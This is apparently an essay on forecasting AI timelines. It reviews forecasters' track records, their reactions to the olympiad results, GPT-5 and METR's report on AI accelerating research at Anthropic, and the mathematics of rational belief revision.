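| Making games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent visual novel or ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper that a top journal could publish | Arguable |

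Her probabilities implied expected totals of four easier tasks and one harder task completed by AI by the end of the year. By mid-August, AI had completed about three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. That was fairly close to the expected totals with four and a half months left, and she concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

Some predictions were hard to mark. Cotra used two AI models for much of the marking, and they gave different answers on whether the birthday party had probably happened without being reported or probably hadn't happened at all. She sided with the second answer but called the case unclear, because a sufficiently expensive set-up might work and nobody wants to pay that much for a child's party. Readers told her that AI could find the proofs for the journal paper but could not explain them well enough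 to write them up. She thought her prediction had been beaten "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

### Did anyone change their mind?

Several forecasters changed their methods after a bad score. Steinhardt began making his own formal forecasts, and after the second year he concluded that experts' written numerical forecasts deserve more trust than their casual conversation. He later found that one participant in the 2022 tournament had cited the MATH forecast of 12.7% and written, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" Todd says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

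Fewer people have traced a change in their long-range dates to a score, and Lifland is the clearest case. He commented under Steinhardt's post that he would think about what the results meant for his timelines, and in July 2022 he brought his median date for AGI ten years closer. In August 2026, Cotra was more reluctant to update. She did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes she had also forecast, such as the 5% she gave to AI beating top human experts at everything by the end of the year. She had picked her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes tasks easier for AI.

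LEAP's panelists changed their views a little after nine months in which results mostly exceeded their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, superforecasters most often expected AI's impact by 2040 to be that of a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. By spring 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century", like electricity. The timing suggests that the surprises had some effect, but the institute did not test whether the panelists with the worst scores changed their views the most, and the news they had all read could also explain the shift.

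The scores can also be used to check what the best short-range forecasters believe about the long run. If they mostly shared one view, outsiders would have a reason to adopt it. For the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

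This result is weaker than it sounds, because accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Noise shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Many of its questions also had nothing to do with AI, and it compared accuracy with beliefs about risk rather than dates.

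Epoch AI used the AI Digest survey to compare respondents' accuracy directly with their timelines. On the five benchmark questions, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected it later scored +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and one at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. But 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey included few true sceptics. Epoch AI was comparing people with short timelines to people with slightly longer ones, and someone like Erdil would hardly have been represented.

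The Forecasting Research Institute plans to repeat the exercise with LEAP by finding the panelists who were most accurate on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and seeing what else they believe. That should be a better test because it has more questions about AI and a wider range of opinion.

Even an excellent record of forecasting benchmark scores may be weak evidence that someone can predict when AI will transform the economy. RE-Bench is meant to track the automation of AI research, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Hardly anyone deserves much credit for that, because forecasters with medians as far apart as 2030 and 2060 mostly agreed about 2026.

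The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, except that revenue grew faster than even its very bullish respondents expected. But $30 billion a year in revenue is only about a thousandth of American GDP, so a forecaster can be wrong about it by a factor of two without being wrong about the economy.

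More questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030, including ones on labour force participation and the share of American GDP from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

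## Does the same evidence move both sides?

People with short and long timelines follow the same AI news, so each big result could bring their forecasts closer together. Since mid-2025, three events have led many of them to explain their conclusions publicly: the olympiad gold medals, the release of GPT-5, and METR's report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

### What the gold medals added

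AI's gold medals at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 were a great surprise by the standard of older forecasts, such as the 8% chance Christiano gave in 2022. But Epoch AI argued in its essay on the contest that the medals revealed almost nothing about new abilities, because of the particular problems that happened to come up.

Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. The easiest problem of 2025 got a 5, and problems he calls "brutal" get a 50. A contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 Chen rated five of the six at 25 or below, which had happened only one other time since 2000, and the remaining one at 50. An AI that could barely solve a 25 and an AI that could solve a 45 would have earned the same medal.

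Other systems had already managed problems at least as hard as the five.

| System | Contest | Chen's rating of the hardest problem it solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, Google's specialised proof system | 2024 IMO | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | 2025 American olympiad | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the best of many attempts | 2025 IMO | 25 |
| The gold-medal models from OpenAI and Google | 2025 IMO | 25 |

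Epoch AI also read the proofs. The models solved the hardest of the five solved problems with the obvious approach, plugging in prime numbers. On the easiest, a person can see that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI was more impressed by the models' reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap.

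The two readings are compatible, because they compare the medals with what people expected at different times. A result to which someone gave probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, which is 3.6 bits for Christiano's 8% and 1.3 bits for the 40% that Manifold's traders gave just before the news. By this rough measure, three years of smaller results had accounted for almost two-thirds of the surprise before the contest. Someone who had kept up with those results therefore had much less left to learn in July 2025 than someone who had last thought about the question in 2022.

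How much the medals matter also depends on what a person thinks is holding AI back. If it is held back because one wrong step spoils a long argument, as Barnett once thought, then five flawless proofs at the first attempt are important evidence, even if the problems were ordinary. Someone who thinks AI lacks originality learned very little, since neither model solved the only problem that clearly required it.

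### GPT-5 and the jump that did not come

tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the best earlier models. Its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was also a modest improvement on the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes.

Greenblatt lengthened his timeline that month. At the start of 2025 he had given a 25% chance that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. He lowered those estimates to about 15% and 45%.

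Greenblatt had thought progress might be even faster than it was in 2025, though horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. AI companies were training much larger models than GPT-4 and greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. He had thought this might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. Several of the larger training runs had finished, including GPT-5's, and none had brought a very large jump. The fast doubling might also have been a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth closer to the old rate.

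He based his new forecast on a calculation. A working month is about 400 times as long as 25 minutes, which is 8.6 doublings. At the 170 days per doubling that he now expected, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He expected automation to speed up AI research substantially only after that, and he thought full automation of research engineering would probably take more than another year. For full automation by the start of 2029, AI would probably have to be able to do month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. He gave that a 25% chance.

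Greenblatt also saw a reason in the same data to shorten his timeline. Steady, fast growth made it less likely that AI would level off soon after GPT-4, which should raise the chance of automation by 2033. He gave more weight to the missing jump. A sceptic who had expected AI to level off, and had never expected a jump, would have had only the reason to shorten.

Other people drew different conclusions from the release:

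- A commenter on tdo's post compared the 25-minute horizon with the four hours that the steepest curve in AI 2027 gave for the end of the year, and called it strong evidence against that curve.
- A reader on Redwood Research's blog suggested that OpenAI had wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, in which case GPT-5 was a poor guide to what the company could build. Greenblatt replied that most of his update did not come from GPT-5, and that the release had merely prompted him to write it up.
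- The forecaster Peter Wildeford gave his review, *GPT-5*, the subtitle "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people".
- Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said GPT-5 had been exactly on the existing trend, though the public had thought it a massive flop.

Dwarkesh Patel expected long timelines for a reason that GPT-5's test scores could hardly confirm or refute. In June 2025 he argued that companies had not reorganised their work around language models because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of them, as the models could not learn on the job the way an employee does. He gave even odds that AI able to do so in any white-collar role would arrive by 2032. A model with much better test scores that still could not learn on the job would have fitted his view just as well as GPT-5 did.

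Opinion of AI agents improved within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and thought they would take a decade to work, but in December he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with the change. He says he was surprised that agents had become much more useful, because he had seen no progress on continual learning, the ability Patel thought was missing.

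Greenblatt's revision has held up poorly on the measure he used. If the 50% horizon had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's level, it would have reached about 15 hours by November 2026. It had reached about a working week by then, although on a revised set of tasks. Greenblatt reasoned carefully from the evidence he had, but revised his forecast in the wrong direction.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

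The METR report that changed the most people's views came out on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

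METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, and only those tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The last column of the table below applies that share to each estimate, using 1 + 0.8 × (speed − 1).

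| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Speed from AI alone, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.6) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 matters a great deal because Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The figure of 1.4 would put AI's contribution at the top of that range and give Greenblatt hardly any reason to change the forecast. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low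 or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this on trust.

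Mowshowitz treats the hidden evidence as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, and METR's conclusion is more credible because its staff had not expected to find much acceleration. But METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and someone who distrusts the conclusion cannot find out which one METR chose, or why.

### From a doubling to 1.7

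Five days later, Lifland and colleagues estimated the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7, which they considered five months ahead of AI 2027. Taking 80% of the extra speed in Anthropic's index, as in the table, gives the same number. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives almost the same result.

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress requires AI to speed up researchers by far more than 1.7. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.) For a doubling of overall progress, her argument goes like this:

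1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments stay on trend, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
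3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, it takes still more labour to keep up the pace, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's result.

This also helps to explain why even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive from the group's computer model, had given a speed-up of 1.7 less than a 4% chance. His August estimates imply that AI would make programmers about 2.5 times as fast by November. Cotra's reasoning requires several times as much, so METR's result meant either that AI was helping researchers far more than Kokotajlo had thought, or that each bit of help produced more progress than the model allowed. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for the failure but could not settle on one.

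They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each index point | July or December 2027 |
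| Keep only the model runs in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw on the same company's figures or on METR's reading of them. The February date is the least reliable, because fewer than one in 25 runs of Kokotajlo's version of the model reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The method discards all the other runs and bases the date on those few. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

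### Who moved, and why they could

Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Kokotajlo now thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano said that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon and might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. In 2022 he had given transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040.

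These people already believed that AI would speed up AI research, which would then produce much more capable AI. On that view, a measurement of the speed-up is about the most informative number anyone could publish. In the spring of 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already set out Greenblatt's view that a fourfold speed-up of all the work Anthropic's employees do was very unlikely, and that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it had happened.

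Patel's move is more interesting because he did not share this view in 2025. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and he says it is totally wrong to think GPT-6 could already do all white-collar work. He moved his date without giving up the argument behind his old one. Presumably he now thinks AI can do enough research to find the missing abilities, so their absence is less of an obstacle.

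Tom Davidson separated two conclusions that others had run together. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he makes a strong update towards AI soon automating AI research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that until it reaches superintelligence. The explosion depends on a loop. More capable AI does more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. An earlier version of Davidson's post goes through the loop link by link:

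- Recent gains in capability brought much more research labour than he had expected.
- Progress roughly doubled without running short of computing power for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but not a shortage later on, which he had always found more plausible.
- Some of the faster progress came because AI had become easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, so a given amount of effort bought more than he had thought.

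Davidson adds that anyone who accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI labour caused it should conclude that research effort yields more than they had believed.

### Three replies

Another way out of Davidson's dilemma is that Anthropic spent more on experiments. Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, came to doubt them within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In Greenblatt's model of research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

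In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if Anthropic expanded its R&D computing power in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. AI could still be the underlying cause in that case, since it made the extra computers worth buying, but the distinction matters for the next two years because a company can't keep buying computers ahead of trend forever.

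Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds researchers up by anything like 10 times. Greenblatt's model makes progress in software proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI makes every researcher 7 times as fast, giving it up would hurt a company as much as losing 91% of its experimental computing power (7^(0.55/0.45) is about 11, and one-eleventh is about 9%). By a similar calculation, the company would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up AI. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree to either trade. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

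This is the best evidence against the higher estimates, though it comes from a different company and measures only the improvement since GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. It is still much better than the poll behind the Anthropic staff's figure of 12, in which people reacted to a message with emoji. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up in public tests, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help decided the race, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind.

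Tadepalli's most basic objection would stand even if every number in METR's report were right. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they doubt that the resulting AI would outdo experts in everything else, because that may require data from outside AI research and practice at tasks with no clear right answer. METR studied research at an AI company and did not examine that further step. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to take a firm position.

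Ramez Naam doubts both the measure of progress and the self-improvement loop. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, mentions that Naam had earlier tried to put the model's score on the public scale to challenge the size of the jump Anthropic had shown. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. METR's figure of 1.9 is based on the same index. Naam has also argued for years that the difficulty of building a better mind may grow faster than the ability of the minds building it, so that each round of improvement takes longer than the last. A doubling of speed over one year is some evidence against him, but Davidson accepts that the loop could still weaken later.

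Mowshowitz objects from the opposite side. He agrees with the direction of the updates but asks why anyone needed METR to make them: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." Anthropic had already published relevant figures. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In September, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of Anthropic's research AI was doing. About six weeks before METR's report, the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

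Mowshowitz is partly right to criticise the forecasters for being slow. But the estimate of 1.5 appeared only after the AI Futures Project had made its August forecasts, and Anthropic had a reason to make its progress look impressive because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR was more credible, as an unpaid outside group that had expected to find little, so it was reasonable to update again when it confirmed the claim. Mowshowitz, who had already updated, made only minor changes. He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which is more cautious than the forecasters he criticises.

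### The same update, a wider gap

Two people can agree completely about METR's report and still move further apart because of it. Suppose both thought there was a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the report raises both estimates to 60%. One thinks there is an 80% chance that automated research would quickly lead to AI that beats every expert, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. Their probabilities of reaching such AI this way rise from 24% and 6% to 48% and 12%, so the gap between them grows from 18 to 36 percentage points.

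| | Chance before the report | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the further step likely (80%) | 24% | 48% | +24 points |
| Thinks the further step unlikely (20%) | 6% | 12% | +6 points |

Both sides have doubled their forecasts, and neither has been stubborn or careless. But the gap between them has grown from 18 to 36 percentage points, and a headline about their views would report one big change and one small one.

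Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, differ in much this way. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded three weeks after METR's report, Erdil says they disagree mainly about the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could improve itself enormously without more computers or real-world data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years and says the evidence does not justify a higher estimate. He says Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

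Erdil's own dates have still moved earlier. His median for full automation is now 2040, about five years before the date he gave in April 2025 for automating remote work. But reports of faster progress at Anthropic can't do much to weaken his main objection, because Anthropic's computing power was growing the whole time. A stronger test would be whether progress kept accelerating at a company whose computing power had stopped growing, but no leading AI company wants to run that test.

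## How much should a timeline move, and is constant revision a fault?

Kokotajlo moved his dates for advanced AI later for about a year and then earlier again during 2026. Many people followed a similar course. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, forecasts shortened after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, but by the second half of 2025 they were longer than before those models existed. Revisions like these could be sensible responses to news or swings of mood. Probability theory limits how forecasters can expect their own views to change, though it can't determine how much a particular piece of news should have changed them.

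### Tomorrow's average

Suppose a forecaster gives an event *A* the probability P(*A*) and is about to see some evidence that could turn out in several ways. If it turns out as *e*, the new probability will be P(*A* given *e*). Weight each possible new probability by how likely it is, and add them up:

average of tomorrow's probabilities = Σ P(*e*) × P(*A* given *e*)

= Σ P(*A* and *e*) = P(*A*)

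Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold tomorrow. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, but expects to give it 40% on average once next year's models are out, should raise the estimate to 40% now.

The rule excludes a foreseeable average shift, but forecasters can still foresee which way they will probably move, although people often assume they shouldn't be able to. A likely small move one way is fine if an unlikely large move the other way offsets it. Joe Carlsmith (2023) explains this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* with the example of someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 42% overall. They will probably become more worried, but the 80% chance of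 going up by 8 points is exactly balanced by the 20% chance of going down by 32 points.

The rule also limits how likely a large increase can be. If a probability *p* has a chance *q* of growing *x*-fold, that possibility alone contributes *q* × *x* × *p* to the average, which must equal *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance can therefore allow at most a one in ten chance of ever putting it at 50%.

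Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, wrote the essay partly about his own mistake. In 2021 he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the necessary AI systems at 65%. Together these implied that if such systems existed, he would be about 92% sure that everything would be all right. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He thinks he had accepted the arguments intellectually while still expecting normality at a gut level. When he read about an experiment with 25 AI characters living in a simulated town, he felt more inclined to believe he was living in a simulation, even though a friend had predicted something similar months earlier and he had agreed.

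His essay is about risk, but people can make the same mistake with dates. Someone may fully expect next year's AI to handle week-long projects, and know that seeing it do so would shorten their timeline, yet wait to see it before updating.

### What Carlsmith's readers answered

Carlsmith also suggests that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. A sceptic should then expect to become more sceptical over time, and getting steadily more worried is a red flag. He allows for exceptions, such as a boat on a river where the passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall would be big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign along the way will tell them. Most likely they will see no sign and their estimate will rise to 10%, even though they still expect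 to survive.

One reader thought it was easy to find more exceptions. If AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year until 2050 and none afterwards, the remaining risk falls with every year that passes safely. If AI will probably stall before it becomes dangerous, the risk rises with every year that passes without a stall. A steady trend in someone's forecasts is therefore suspicious only if their own view gave them no reason to expect it.

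Another reader defended people who had been slow to shorten their timelines. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would have cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so growth had to stop soon, and an AI winter looked likely unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be closer to six to ten months, so sceptics who later changed their minds had learned something they could not have worked out in advance.

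The most general objection came from a reader who cited work on economic forecasting. Professional forecasts of interest rates and growth err in the same direction for years, and a forecaster's last revision helps to predict the next error. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) showed in *Learning About the Long Run* that perfectly rational forecasters would produce the same patterns if they did not know which model of the economy was true. Short-term ups and downs reveal little about long-term behaviour, so forecasters learn slowly, and in the paper's simulations they were still far from the truth after 70 years.

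These imaginary forecasters obey the averaging rule, because at each step they expect their estimate to stay the same on average. The pattern is visible only in the whole record, looking back. Similarly, a rational person who began with the wrong idea of how AI improves might shorten their timeline many times in a row, so the fact that well-known forecasters repeatedly moved to earlier dates does not prove that they were reacting too slowly.

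Going back and forth is harder to excuse. Under the 1/*x* limit, someone at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%, and someone at 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. One of Carlsmith's readers worked out that the chance of making that round trip ten times is below half a percent. But the chance of making it once can be as high as 58%, so the swing of 2025 is not by itself evidence of irrationality.

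### Always twenty years away

A median date can move later every year even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is 0.95^*n*, which falls to one half when *n* is about 13.5. After ten years without AGI, the yearly chance is still 5% and the median is still about 13.5 years away, so the median date has moved ten years later.

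It moves back faster if the yearly chance is unknown, because each quiet year also suggests that the chance is low. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for such cases. It treats every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely at the outset. After *N* quiet years, the chance for the next year is then 1/(*N* + 2), and the chance of *k* more quiet years is

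(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1 + *k*)

This is one half when *k* = *N* + 1. After ten more quiet years, the median wait is ten years longer and starts ten years later, so the median date is twenty years later.

| Belief at the end of 2026 | Median date | Median after ten quiet years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will come within 27 years, each equally likely | Mid-2040 | Mid-2045 | 5 years |
| AGI has a 5% chance every year | Mid-2040 | Mid-2050 | 10 years |
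| The yearly chance is constant but unknown, after 13 quiet years | End of 2040 | End of 2060 | 20 years |

Uneventful years give forecasters little reason to revise a timeline if they never expected much to happen in those years. In 2009 Shane Legg gave a 90% range for the arrival of human-level AI, starting in 2018, so its absence before then gave him hardly any reason to move his date.

Davidson does not accept an unmodified Laplace's rule for AGI, because it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in 1956, their first year. He prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. On that assumption, the chance of building AGI in the next year was about 1 in 364 in 2020, and ten more years without AGI would lower it only to 1 in 374. He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it won't be built soon.

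Someone can foresee that their date will probably move later without breaking the averaging rule, which applies to probabilities and average dates but not necessarily to medians. If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is twenty years. There is a 95% chance that the coming year will pass without AGI and the average date will move one year later, and a 5% chance that AGI will arrive nineteen years earlier than expected. Since 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19, the expected change is zero. Anyone still making forecasts has seen only years without AGI, so in this example their average date has only moved later.

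Someone who gives AGI a constant 5% chance of arriving each year could correctly say every year that it was, on average, twenty years away. So the joke that AI is always twenty years away doesn't by itself prove that anyone made an error, though it becomes stronger evidence of one over a long period. If the chance really had been 5% a year since 1956, there would have been less than a 3% chance of going seventy years without AGI. Long before then, forecasters should have started to suspect that the rate was lower and predicted a longer wait, unless other evidence suggested otherwise.

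Progress can justify keeping the expected wait for AGI the same, or shortening it, as years pass. Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years of trying, 8% when he counted years of researchers' work, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. Research work and computing power were increasing quickly, so the coming years would contain many more attempts at AGI than the same number of past years. This is a fair defence of recent forecasters whose expected wait hasn't grown, but a weaker one of those in the 1970s, who had much less progress to point to.

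### How much swinging is too much?

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the averaging rule into a test that does not require knowing what the forecaster saw. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should on average be getting closer to an answer.

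The proof is short. If a probability goes from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

When the forecaster's probability is *p*, the factor (2*p* − 1) is fixed and (*p* − *p*′) averages zero by the averaging rule, so the whole expression averages zero.

A forecaster's probability of AGI by a certain year might go from 30% to 50%, then to 25%, then to 55%. The movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is 0.2² + 0.25² + 0.3² = 0.1925. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rises by 0.0375, from 0.21 to 0.2475. The forecaster has moved a lot and ended up slightly less certain, which looks bad.

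One path like this doesn't prove irrationality, though, because the equality holds only on average and the news may really have been that confusing. Augenblick and Rabin give an upper limit on how often a rational person's movement can exceed a given amount. For someone who starts at 30%, an observer can reject rationality with 95% confidence only once movement passes about 2.5, which would take roughly forty swings of 25 points each.

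Too little movement in a single path is even weaker evidence of a mistake. One reply to *Is Metaculus slow to update*, a LessWrong post, describes a bet that a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. The chance starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61%, 57%, 52% and eventually 0%. The movement adds up to 0.05, about a fifth of the starting uncertainty of 0.23, but every step is correct. When a zero does come up, the probability jumps to 100%, and these cases bring the average movement up to 0.23.

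An average over many forecasts can show that people revise too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied about 593,000 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Volunteers who revised too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second, so it seems to be a lasting trait. On Betfair, a sports betting exchange, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal once the researchers removed what looked like trading noise.

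### Which timeline records could the test use?

Augenblick and Rabin's test would suit AI timelines because it can work before anyone knows the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found that several forecasting methods have all moved towards earlier dates, but that too few of their predictions have resolved to show how well calibrated they are. The test needs probabilities for a fixed event by a fixed deadline, preferably recorded on dates chosen in advance, because forecasters who publish only when they have changed their minds leave out the times when they did not.

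Most published timelines are dates, which are much harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any series of expected values, however wild, could come from a rational person who thought extreme outcomes possible. To judge the revisions, an outsider also has to know the forecaster's variance. If a forecaster's uncertainty has a standard deviation of ten years, the variance starts at 100. By the time AGI arrives, the squared changes in their mean date should add up to about 100, or eleven revisions of three years each. Someone who reports that much uncertainty should expect either many revisions or a few large ones.

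No published study appears to have applied the test to AI timelines. The closest is probably *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied it to the beliefs of AI agents as they worked on biochemical problems. *Martingale Score* (2025) used a related test on language models' reasoning, checking whether a model's starting opinion predicted which way that opinion would move.

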